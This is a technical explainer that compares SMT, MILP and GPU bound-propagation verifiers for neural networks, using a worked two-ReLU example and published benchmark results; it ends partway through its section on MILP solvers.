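# Simplex-based SMT verifiers for neural networks compared with MILP and GPU bound-propagation verifiers

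## The verification question and three ways of answering it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given region. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Training sets the weights, so no programmer specifies what the network should do in a particular situation. Testing can find bad outputs, but it cannot cover every input in a region of real-valued inputs, because there are infinitely many.

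In a well-known early case, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, whereas *Reluplex* proved statements about whole regions of encounters, for example that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. The other common kind of property is robustness, which requires an image classifier to keep its answer when no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε.

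Three kinds of tool can produce such proofs. SMT solvers built on the simplex method, of which Marabou is the main example, come from automated logic. Mixed-integer programming (MILP) solvers, such as the commercial product Gurobi, come from operations research. The newest kind runs on graphics processors and combines a fast way of computing bounds with a systematic search; its leading example is α,β-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools that entered the field's annual contest. α,β-CROWN came first, and Marabou is not on the list. On a problem small enough to do by hand, the three methods turn out to be closely related.

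### Queries, answers and what a verifier promises

Verifiers work on the negation of the property. The user's query consists of the network and a description of a violation, and the verifier must find an input that meets the description or prove that none exists. If it finds one, the answer is SAT (satisfiable) and the input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and the property holds throughout the region. VNN-COMP specification files follow the same convention and define counterexamples. To ask whether a classifier is robust, the file lists the ways the network could choose another class, joined by "or".

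*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić et al., 2022) gives the usual formal version of the question. Every hidden unit gets two variables, a value z before the non-linear function and a value h after it. Linear equations tie each z to the h values that feed it, and a further constraint ties each h to its own z. The input must lie in the region, and the output must violate the property. A satisfying assignment contains a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. An UNSAT answer has no such simple check because it is a claim about infinitely many inputs.

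A verifier is sound if it never reports UNSAT when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, in exact arithmetic and with enough time, it settles every query in its class. Neither property implies the other. A program that always answers "unknown", for example, is sound but settles no queries. Practical incomplete verifiers compute a bound on the output. If the bound rules out a violation, the answer is UNSAT; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

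Soundness and completeness both weaken in practice. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, resolving only some of its queries, although a longer limit lets it resolve more. Every instance in the competition has a timeout, so completeness there is a matter of degree. Rounding error can undermine soundness, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged for their floating-point implementation.

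### Phases, and why there can be so many of them

The difficulty comes entirely from the non-linear function. The most common one in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). It has two phases and is linear in each. When z is at least 0, the ReLU is active and returns z; otherwise it is inactive and returns 0.

Choosing a phase for every ReLU in the network makes each ReLU constraint linear and adds a condition on the sign of z. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) explains that if the property is also linear, the whole query becomes a linear program. Linear programs are easy to solve by the standards of this subject, but n ReLUs with undecided phases allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and any of them could contain a counterexample. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a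 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance.

The number of phase combinations overstates the difficulty for two reasons. First, if a verifier can show that z stays positive or stays negative over the whole input region, the ReLU has only one possible phase and adds no combinations. Such a ReLU is called stable, and an undecided one is called unstable. Tjeng and colleagues attribute much of their success on larger networks to the large share of ReLUs that are stable when the input region is small. Second, fixing the phases of some ReLUs can determine the phases of others. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often saw that after they fixed the phases of about a tenth of the ReLUs, the resulting bounds determined all the rest.

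### A network with two ReLUs

The following network has one input x, two hidden units and one output y, and the aim is to prove that y ≤ 0.6 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. The query is:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h2 = ReLU(x)
- y = h1 − 2·h2
- y ≥ 0.6

(The exact negation would be y > 0.6. Linear solvers prefer constraints that include their boundary, and refuting y ≥ 0.6 proves very slightly more than necessary.)

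Because the network has a single input, we can read the answer from its graph. Below x = −0.5 both ReLUs are inactive and y is 0. From −0.5 to 0 only h1 is active, and y rises as x + 0.5. Above 0 both are active, and y falls as x + 0.5 − 2x = 0.5 − x. The maximum is 0.5, at x = 0, so the property holds and a correct verifier must return UNSAT. Only three of the four phase combinations occur, because having h1 inactive and h2 active would require x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0 at once.

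A network with thousands of inputs cannot be graphed, so a verifier computes bounds instead. The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a range for each value forward through the network. Here x + 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so h1 lies in [0, 1.5]; h2 lies in [0, 1]; and y can be at most 1.5 − 2·0 = 1.5. This bound is valid but far too loose, because it combines h1 at its largest, which requires x = 1, with h2 at zero, which requires x ≤ 0. Interval arithmetic does not track that both values depend on the same x.

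A linear relaxation keeps the connection. It replaces each ReLU by linear inequalities that contain every true behaviour and some false ones. The standard version, due to Ehlers, applies to a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a plot of h against z, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so this is called the triangle relaxation. Some papers call it the Planet relaxation, after Ehlers's tool. No set of linear inequalities can give a tighter relaxation of a single ReLU considered by itself, because the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line.

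For h1, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the upper side of the triangle is h1 ≤ 0.75(x + 1). For h2, only the lower sides matter, h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x, because y gets larger as h2 gets smaller. For x ≤ 0, the largest possible y is therefore 0.75(x + 1), which rises with x, and for x ≥ 0 it is 0.75(x + 1) − 2x = 0.75 − 1.25x, which falls. The peak is 0.75, at x = 0. This is half the interval bound but still above 0.6, so an incomplete verifier with only this relaxation would report "unknown" even though the property is true.

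### The SMT solver: propose, check, repair

An SMT solver combines a search over logical cases with a procedure for some theory, here linear arithmetic. The procedure is the simplex method, which solves linear constraints by moving between candidate solutions, swapping one variable for another at each step. It handles only the relaxed constraints, which leave out the bend in a ReLU.

Given the relaxed query, the simplex solver may well return x = 0, h1 = 0.75, h2 = 0. This assignment satisfies all the linear constraints and gives y = 0.75, which meets y ≥ 0.6. But h1 should equal ReLU(0.5) = 0.5. The assignment is possible only because of the triangle relaxation, so the SMT solver has to repair it or rule it out.

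The solver can try to repair the violated ReLU. Lowering h1 to 0.5 fixes it, but y drops to 0.5, which violates y ≥ 0.6. The solver could instead keep h1 at 0.75 and raise its input to match by setting x = 0.25. But then h2 must also rise to 0.25, and y falls to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Each repair breaks another constraint because no counterexample exists. On a satisfiable query, repairs can succeed, and the solver then finishes without considering cases. For example, if the violation condition were y ≥ 0.4, lowering h1 to 0.5 would produce a counterexample at x = 0.

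When repairs stop making progress, the solver splits the problem by picking a ReLU and treating its two phases separately. Reluplex, the 2017 algorithm from which Marabou descends, split on a ReLU after five attempts to fix it. Marabou now uses a different procedure by default, which steers the linear solver towards assignments with smaller ReLU violations. Marabou's relaxation also differs from Reluplex's. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) noted in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Reluplex used the flat upper bound h ≤ u where Ehlers used the sloping side of the triangle. On the two-ReLU network, the flat bound allows h1 = 1.5 together with h2 = 0, which gives 1.5, no better than intervals. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues use the triangle in their Marabou implementation.

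### The MILP solver: a switch for each ReLU

Mixed-integer linear programming allows linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode a ReLU, one adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1 and records the phase. In the form that Tjeng and colleagues use, h1 becomes:

h1 ≥ 0,  h1 ≥ x + 0.5,  h1 ≤ 1.5d,  h1 ≤ x + 0.5 + 0.5(1 − d)

Setting d = 0 turns the third constraint into h1 ≤ 0, so h1 is 0, and the second then forces x + 0.5 ≤ 0. This is the inactive phase. Setting d = 1 turns the fourth constraint into h1 ≤ x + 0.5, which together with the second gives h1 = x + 0.5. This is the active phase. The constants 1.5 and 0.5 are the earlier upper bound u and the size of the lower bound l. A second switch does the same for h2. The encoding is exact, with no false behaviours, and a general-purpose solver can solve the resulting problem.

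Such a solver begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. Then h1 can be as large as the smaller of 1.5d and x + 1 − 0.5d. The first grows with d and the second shrinks, so h1 reaches its maximum where they are equal, at d = (x + 1)/2. Both are then 0.75(x + 1), which is the sloping side of the triangle again. The maximum of y is therefore still 0.75, at x = 0 and d = 0.5, a value that matches neither phase of the ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues remark in a footnote that the agreement with Ehlers is general. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) proves that fixing a switch to 0 or 1 has the same effect as fixing the ReLU's phase.

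The result depends on the constants. Several earlier encodings replaced both u and −l with a single constant M, which here would be 1.5. The same calculation then gives h1 ≤ 0.5x + 1 and a bound on y of 1.0 instead of 0.75. Both encodings are exact when the switches must be whole numbers, but a solver generally has to search more when it starts from looser constants.

### Bound propagation: one line at a time

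The third method never calls a linear-programming solver. It starts from the output, y = h1 − 2·h2, and works backwards, replacing each ReLU by a single straight line until only the input is left. To get an upper bound on y it needs an upper line for h1, whose coefficient is positive, and a lower line for h2, whose coefficient is negative. The upper line is the sloping side of the triangle, 0.75(x + 1). For the lower line any a·x with a between 0 and 1 will do, because each such line stays at or below ReLU(x). Substituting gives

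y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2a·x = 0.75 + (0.75 − 2a)x

A linear function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the bound is 0.75 + |0.75 − 2a|. In a real network, this last step also takes little computation, because the sign of each coefficient determines which end of that input's range to use.

The bound now depends on the slope a. With a = 0 it is 1.5, and with a = 1 it is 2, which is worse than the bound from plain intervals. The best slope is a = 0.375, where the x term vanishes and the bound is 0.75.

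This result matches the linear program's because the line h2 ≥ a·x is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower sides, with weight 1 − a on h2 ≥ 0 and weight a on h2 ≥ x. Choosing the slope therefore sets how much of each constraint to use, and a linear-programming solver makes the same choice when it proves its optimum. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this equivalence, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends it to problems where some ReLUs already have a fixed phase. In these problems, the best parameters give exactly the linear-programming bound if the ranges [l, u] are held fixed. Poor parameters give a weaker but still valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time and remain sound. α,β-CROWN uses a gradient method to tune these parameters for many subproblems at once on a GPU.

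### One split finishes the proof

All three methods have now reached 0.75, and none can get lower without considering cases. So they split on h1.

In the active case, h1 = x + 0.5 exactly, so no relaxation of h1 is needed. The output is x + 0.5 − 2·h2, and since h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x, its largest value is 0.5, at x = 0. Bound propagation gets the same bound by using a lower bound on h2 with slope 0.5, since x + 0.5 − 2(0.5x) is 0.5 for every x. In the inactive case, h1 = 0, so y = −2·h2 is at most 0. Both bounds are under 0.6 and the two cases cover every input, so the query is UNSAT and the property holds. Neither case requires deciding the phase of h2. The SMT and MILP solvers use the same two cases, but the SMT solver finds that each contradicts y ≥ 0.6, while the MILP solver sets d to 1 and then to 0.

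Splitting on h2 first would have cut the input region at zero, because the input of h2 is x itself. If the verifier keeps the old triangle for h1, this split doesn't improve the bound, which stays at 0.75 in both halves because both contain x = 0. If the verifier recomputes the range of x + 0.5 after the split, the range for x in [0, 1] is [0.5, 1.5], so h1 is active and y = 0.5 − x. For x in [−1, 0] the range is [−0.5, 0.5], which gives a smaller triangle and a maximum of 0.5. Recomputing ranges therefore makes up for a bad choice of ReLU, but it takes time at every split. Bunel and colleagues found that updating only some of the layers can be enough, depending on the problem.

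Completeness can fail on an impossible combination of phases, such as h1 inactive and h2 active, which requires both x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0. In this case y = −2x, and a bound propagation that ignores the two conditions computes a bound of 2 over the whole interval, at x = −1. It cannot improve this bound by splitting further because no undecided ReLUs remain. A linear-programming solver would detect the contradiction immediately, and Xu and colleagues called one when necessary. Wang and colleagues instead attach an adjustable multiplier to each split condition (the β in β-CROWN). In an impossible case, raising the multipliers drives the bound down without limit. The verifier can detect this, which makes the search complete without an external solver.

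### The same search underneath

The procedure in the example is called branch-and-bound. It splits a query into subproblems, computes a bound for each, discards those whose bound rules out a violation, and splits the others again. Bunel and colleagues argued that most existing complete methods were versions of it, and worked through Reluplex and Ehlers's Planet in detail to show that both are special cases. They describe a method by how it picks the next subproblem, how it splits it and how it bounds the results. A method can split on phases or cut the input region into smaller boxes. Cutting the input region works well when there are few inputs, but they found it inadequate for large networks.

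SMT researchers describe their own tools in much the same way. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues write that the families of complete verifiers "differ primarily in their techniques for bounding and branching", and *Sum-of-Infeasibilities* sets out a generic search that first tightens bounds, then solves a relaxation, and branches if the solution violates a ReLU. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) also treats SMT-based solvers and GPU tools as instances of branch-and-bound. This description leaves out that SMT solvers can learn from a contradiction which combinations of phases to avoid later, as Planet and Reluplex both did, but this learning prunes the same tree of cases.

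The three approaches also overlap in practice, because the tools borrow from one another. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou runs CROWN-style bound propagation by default at every new search state, and that it can pass its linear programs, or the whole query, to Gurobi. The α,β-CROWN team uses a mixed-integer formulation on smaller networks. A speed difference between two of these tools is therefore weak evidence about the simplex method or bound propagation itself, unless the comparison holds the rest of the program fixed.

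The families differ first in how much computation a bound takes. A linear-programming solver finds the best bound its relaxation allows and detects infeasible cases along the way, but Wang and colleagues describe it as computationally demanding on large networks and hard to run in parallel on a GPU. Bound propagation consists mostly of the matrix operations that GPUs were designed for, so it can process far more subproblems in the same time, even if some of the bounds are a little worse.

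The tools also differ in the evidence they provide for their answers. A SAT result always comes with an input that the user can run through the network, and the competition rules require a tool that claims a violation to prove it. An UNSAT result may come with no evidence, in which case the user has to trust the program and its arithmetic. Marabou can optionally record the tree of splits, with a certificate of contradiction at each leaf. For the network above, that tree would have two leaves.

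## The case for GPU branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound's running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time spent on each. A linear-programming solver keeps the number of subproblems down by finding the best bound its relaxation allows. The α,β-CROWN team instead reduces the time per subproblem. It argues that a GPU can bound so many subproblems at once that the search finishes sooner, even though looser bounds make the tree much larger.

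The most direct evidence comes from two verifiers that used the same rule for choosing which ReLU to split. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on 100 robustness queries about a small classifier of CIFAR-10 images (tiny photographs in ten classes), with a limit of one hour per query. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 branches per query, took 226 seconds on average and left 6 queries unsolved. An earlier verifier that got its bounds from a linear-programming solver examined about 1,000 branches per query, took 2,368 seconds on average and left 36 unsolved. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures came from other researchers' machines, but the difference in speed is large. β-CROWN examined about 2,250 branches a second, while the earlier verifier examined fewer than one every two seconds.

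Spending more computation on a single bound also worked less well than β-CROWN with branching. On one network for handwritten digits, a linear program with the triangle relaxation proved robustness for 14% of the test images, taking 40 seconds per image. Semidefinite programming, which uses a tighter relaxation, reached 43.4% but took over 20 hours per image. β-CROWN with branching reached 70.5% in 21 seconds per image, and attacks on the network showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%.

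Other tool builders have also moved to GPUs. VNN-COMP lets each team choose between machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists four of seven tools on the GPU machine. A year later, Ladner and colleagues list ten of thirteen, although the CPU machine had twice as many processor cores and twice as much memory. α,β-CROWN came first in both years.

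### From the output back to the input

α,β-CROWN treats each query as a function f that must stay positive. For the two-ReLU network above, f is 0.6 − y, which equals 0.6 − h1 + 2·h2. To find a lower bound on f, the program starts with the row of coefficients on the last hidden layer, here (−1, 2), and carries it back one layer at a time.

As before, the program replaces each unstable ReLU by a single line: the upper one, with slope u/(u − l), where the coefficient is negative, and a lower one, with an adjustable slope α (called a in the earlier example), where it is positive. A stable ReLU has slope 1 or 0. With these slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D, the layer's weights in a matrix W and the current coefficients in a row A, one step back is

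A_new = A · D · W

and the program collects the constant terms separately. When it reaches the input it has a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds f in the region. If the region contains every input within ε of a point x₀ in each coordinate, the minimum of that function is

a·x₀ − ε‖a‖₁ + c

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the example this gives −0.15 − |2α − 0.75|, the earlier bound on y seen from the other side.

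The lines depend on the range [l, u] of each ReLU's input, so the program first computes these ranges by running the same backward pass from every hidden unit, starting with the earliest layers.

### Tuning the slopes, enforcing the splits

To improve the slopes, the program computes the gradient, which measures how the bound changes with each slope, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the bound. It typically repeats this 20 times. The software that trains neural networks already computes such gradients on GPUs. Xu and colleagues reported that this method ran up to five times as fast as the best verifiers of 2020.

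The range [l, u] of each hidden unit can also have its own set of slopes. A network with L layers of d units would then have on the order of L²d² slopes, so Wang and colleagues let the units in a layer share them, which reduces the number to the order of L²d. Tuning these slopes tightens l and u, and the final bound can then be tighter than the one a linear-programming solver finds with fixed ranges.

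In practice α,β-CROWN did this only at the start of the search. Wang and colleagues found that recomputing every range after every split took too much computation, so they updated only the ranges of the ReLUs they had split. This gave looser bounds but let the program get through many more subproblems, which worked better on most models.

To enforce a split condition, β-CROWN adds a term containing the multiplier β to f: −βz if the split says z ≥ 0, and +βz if it says z < 0, with β never negative. Wherever the condition holds, the term is zero or less, so any lower bound on the new sum is also a lower bound on f. The step back through a layer becomes

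A_new = (A · D + β · S) · W

where S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for a ReLU split to active, +1 for one split to inactive and 0 for the rest. At the input, the bound is

min f ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of  (a + Pβ)·x₀ − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ + q·β + c

where P and q record how the multipliers change the coefficients and the constant. For fixed slopes and ranges this expression is concave in β, which means that gradient steps cannot get stuck at a false peak.

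Suppose the verifier splits h2 in the example and takes the inactive half, where x < 0. Then h2 is 0 and f is at least −0.15 − 0.75x. Bound propagation still minimises this over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and returns −0.9, at x = 1, which the split has excluded. Adding βx gives −0.15 − (0.75 − β)x. At β = 0.75 the x term disappears and the bound is −0.15, the same as a linear-programming solver would find. This requires only one extra addition per layer.

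### Thousands of subproblems in one batch

In each round, the program takes a batch of unverified subproblems, splits each in two and bounds all the halves together. The subproblems share the network's weights and differ only in their slopes, multipliers and ranges, so the program can stack their coefficient rows into one array and move the whole batch back a layer with a single multiplication by that layer's weight matrix W.

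A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work fastest when they all run the same instructions on different data. Matrix multiplication fits this well because each entry of the product is a sum that doesn't depend on any other entry, and the number and order of the operations are fixed before the program starts.

The simplex method is less suited to GPUs. Each swap of variables, or pivot, updates a factorised matrix that describes the current solution. The choice of the next pivot depends on this update, so the pivots for one problem have to run in order. Many problems can run in parallel, but each swaps different variables, reads different parts of its own matrix and stops after a different number of pivots. Separate processor cores handle these differences easily, but the units of a GPU have to run in step, so they are idle much of the time.

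The hardware accounts for only part of the speed. Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN, with a better splitting rule, on a single CPU core, and it still took only about a tenth of the older verifier's time. On the easiest of their three CIFAR-10 models, both versions examined an average of 41 branches per query, and the GPU was about eight times faster, taking 5.7 seconds to the CPU's 47. On the first model in the comparison above, the CPU version averaged 249 seconds and examined about 7,900 branches, while the GPU version averaged 118 seconds and examined about 208,000. Those average times understate the difference, because the GPU's three timeouts contribute 108 of its 118 seconds if each counts as a full hour.

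### Cutting planes

Each extra level of splitting can double the number of subproblems, which soon exceeds what any GPU can handle. Much of the team's later work therefore aims to tighten the bounds with methods that still run in a batch.

One way is to add cutting planes, or cuts. In mixed-integer programming, a cut is an extra linear inequality that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional solutions of the relaxation do not. GCP-CROWN, an extension of β-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split, and tunes it by gradient. It originally took its cuts from a MILP solver running on the same query. Zhou et al. (2024) point out that on a large network the solver may not return any cuts before the time limit.

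Their replacement, BICCOS, gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has finished with the subproblem in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive, because its bound ruled out a violation. In terms of the 0-or-1 switches of the MILP encoding, any remaining violation must satisfy

d1 + d3 ≥ 1

This inequality holds in every other part of the tree, including parts where the verifier has split neither ReLU. There the relaxation lets the switches take fractional values, and the cut excludes pairs such as d1 = d3 = 0.4. In general, for a finished subproblem with some ReLUs fixed active and others fixed inactive, the cut requires the sum of the active ReLUs' switches minus the sum of the inactive ReLUs' switches to be at most the number of active ReLUs minus 1. Such cuts are a linear version of the clauses that SMT solvers learn from contradictions.

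A cut that involves many ReLUs excludes very little, so BICCOS tries dropping ReLUs from a finished subproblem and checks whether the remaining ones are enough to rule out a violation. It also grows many shallow search trees before the main search, solely to collect cuts from them. Splitting a ReLU turns its switch into a constant, and rewriting the cuts for each subproblem would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues changed the bound formula to let all subproblems in a batch share one set of cuts.

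*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two methods on the same hardware. On the competition's oval22 benchmark, plain β-CROWN verified 20 queries and BICCOS verified 25, out of at most 29 that could be true. With BICCOS, the average number of subproblems per verified query fell from about 31,000 to 12,700, but the time rose slightly, from 29 to 32 seconds. On a benchmark with larger networks and 100 image classes, BICCOS verified only two more queries than β-CROWN, 121 compared with 119.

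### Splitting and clipping the input

On networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN splits the input region instead of splitting ReLUs. After each split it recomputes all the ranges over a smaller box, which tightens every relaxation in the network. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving one pixel's range barely tightens the relaxations.

Networks with few inputs also tend to be small, so the batches can be very large. On lsnc, a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, α,β-CROWN verified 40 queries in under two minutes total, processing 142 million subproblems.

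*Clip-and-Verify* reduces these numbers by reusing linear functions that the backward pass has already computed. In the inactive half of the split on h2, x < 0 and the lower bound on f was stuck at −0.15. The split condition is a linear constraint on the input, so the verifier can shrink the input interval from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0]. As in the earlier example, this gives h1 a smaller triangle, and the lower bound on f rises to 0.1. Because this bound is positive, that half is verified.

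The paper calls this relaxed clipping. For each constraint and each input, a short formula gives the tightest limit on that input, and the verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden units over the smaller box. In one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass. When the search splits inputs, the constraint comes from the output. The property holds wherever the linear bound on f is already positive, so the verifier can cut away that part of the box.

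Complete clipping uses more computation on the hidden units whose relaxations matter most. For each one, it looks for the best bound under the constraints rather than over a box around the region they define. With a single constraint, the bound is a concave, piecewise-linear function of one multiplier, so the program can find the maximum by sorting the breakpoints. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, which gives a valid bound but not always the best one.

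The table gives each version's total number of subproblems and total time on the queries it verified. The nn4sys networks do jobs inside computer systems. The version in the middle column splits each box and then clips each half separately.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
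| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The number of subproblems fell by about half on nn4sys and by 96% on lsnc. Running time fell much less, and complete clipping made the verifier 80% slower on nn4sys. Kaulen and colleagues record the team's statement in its 2025 competition entry that clipping reduced both problem size and running time by over 50% on controller-stability tasks, but the lsnc times here fell by 27%. The times without clipping seem to come from the 2024 competition's machines, so some of the difference may be due to hardware.

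The effect of clipping varied widely between queries. It made almost no difference on most ACAS Xu queries, which take about a second anyway. On one hard query, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 5.5 million to 112,000 and the time from 19 seconds to 3.6. Another query timed out without clipping and took 7 seconds with it. The biggest effect was on verifying the stability of a simulated quadrotor over a large region, where the unclipped search and relaxed clipping both reached the three-day time limit. Complete clipping finished in 29 hours, after about 1.5 billion subproblems.

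Zhou and colleagues also tried solving complete clipping's small linear programs with Gurobi. In a test on one ACAS Xu query with 30 million such problems, Gurobi's simplex solver took 2.47 seconds per round with a limit of 10 pivots. The GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds, about 880 times faster, with nearly the same average error. Gurobi spent most of its time preparing each problem, so it needed 2.08 seconds even with a limit of one pivot. PDLP, a newer linear-programming solver designed with GPUs in mind, needed 6 seconds at 20 iterations and returned no usable bound in 38% of cases. A GPU would not have been enough for this speedup without a routine written for millions of tiny problems.

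These results qualify the original argument. Looser bounds won in 2021 because the tighter bounds available at the time required a slow solver. Since then, the team has added tighter bounds whenever it could compute them for a whole batch.

### Adoption and costs

Since release R2026a, MATLAB, a commercial product, has had a support package that runs α,β-CROWN on PyTorch and ONNX networks. The package uses a GPU if one is available and otherwise runs on the CPU. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to prove that a collision-avoidance network outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. This proof is part of a longer example on verifying and deploying the system.

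The same example shows how much configuration the verifier needs. It copies more than a dozen settings from a file that the α,β-CROWN team wrote for this benchmark, including batches of 1,000, input splitting and 10,000 restarts for the counterexample search. The team chose those values for the competition's version of the networks, so the user first has to rescale the network's weights and inputs to match. VNN-COMP also runs each tool with parameters from its developers. However, NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool, which also uses a GPU, runs on the competition benchmarks without tuning. α,β-CROWN also needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks, because it switches to a MILP formulation on smaller networks.

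The main advantage of a GPU is that it can bound thousands of subproblems at once, but memory limits how many fit. On a GPU with 24 gigabytes, Wang and colleagues could bound 4,096 subproblems at a time for their smaller CIFAR-10 networks, 256 for a wider one, 10 for a large convolutional network and 8 for a residual network. Batches of 8 lose most of this advantage, although the matrices for each subproblem are larger and still keep the GPU busy. Complete clipping needs additional memory, which grows with the product of the numbers of subproblems, units in the largest layer and constraints. This is one reason to apply it only to selected units.

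Many queries remain unverified. Using both clipping and cuts, Zhou and colleagues verified 131 queries on the 100-class benchmark, where at most 168 could be true. On a small vision transformer, clipping raised the share of verified queries from 59% to 61%, and attacks had found no counterexamples for the rest.

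## The case for MILP solvers

The case for MILP is that most of the software for search, bounding and cutting planes already exists, whereas the α,β-CROWN team wrote its own. A verifier can encode the network once, with a 0-or-1 variable for each undecided ReLU, and pass the problem to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi. The solver simplifies the constraints before it starts (presolve), adds cutting planes, chooses which variable to fix next and divides the subproblems among processor cores. Companies use the same solvers for scheduling and logistics, and a verifier that relies on one can benefit from each new release.

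The choice of solver makes a large difference. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier MIPVerify with three solvers on a handwritten-digit classifier, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gurobi took 3.5 seconds per image on average, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 19 and 36 seconds. With Gurobi, MIPVerify settled every image and found that exactly 4.38% of the test images were vulnerable. With GLPK, almost 4% of the images reached the 20-minute limit, so MIPVerify could only place the figure between 3.5% and 7.3%.

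Even a good solver needs a well-prepared problem. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) included a baseline that passed the raw ReLU constraints to Gurobi and relied on Gurobi's own relaxation. This baseline returned several false counterexamples on 500 queries about a small vehicle-collision network, though most of the other methods solved these queries within about ten seconds.

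### Computing bounds before encoding

The constraints for each switch contain the bounds l and u on the ReLU's input, so the verifier has to compute these first. If the bounds are loose, the relaxation says very little. When the input z is 0, the true output is 0, but once the switch can take fractional values the constraints allow any output up to

−u·l/(u − l)

For h1 in the two-ReLU network, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the error is 0.375. Bounds ten times as wide would increase it to 3.75. The error also widens the ranges in the next layer.

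MIPVerify first computes bounds with interval arithmetic. If these prove that a ReLU is stable, it needs no switch. Otherwise, the tool solves linear programs for the largest and smallest possible z, using the triangle relaxation of the earlier layers. The first layer never needs the linear programs because its inputs vary independently, so the interval bounds are already exact. Tjeng and colleagues also describe a slower option that keeps the switches as integers while bounding z. This gives the tightest possible bounds if the solver finishes, and valid bounds if it stops early.

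An ablation on the same digit classifier removed one step at a time to measure its contribution. Without the interval stage, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds. When the tool computed bounds over all possible images instead of the small region around each one, the time rose to 58 seconds and the average number of subproblems rose from 2 to 650. Replacing l and u with a single constant M raised the time to 4,598 seconds, of which 4,465 were spent computing bounds. The same constants appear in the linear programs that bound later layers, so the looseness probably compounds.

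With all the preparatory steps in place, Gurobi settled over 95% of the images without branching.

### Undecided ReLUs

Tjeng and colleagues found that running time depends much more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number. The table gives their averages per image. The last column shows the number of wrong classes, out of nine, that the bounds alone ruled out.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Time | Classes ruled out |
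|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained with a provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 6.6 |
| Digits, same design, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.1 |
| Digits, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 0 |
| Digits, larger convolutional network | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 6.9 |

The top two networks have the same design, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify because its training left more ReLUs unstable and more classes to exclude. The smallest network was the slowest to verify. MIPVerify ran out of time on 372 of its images for which an incomplete verifier matched to the network's training had already proved robustness.

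The residual network was the largest that any complete verifier had handled at the time, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of its images. That result depended heavily on the training method, which favoured networks with provable bounds. The resulting network misclassified 73% of the test images even without an attack.

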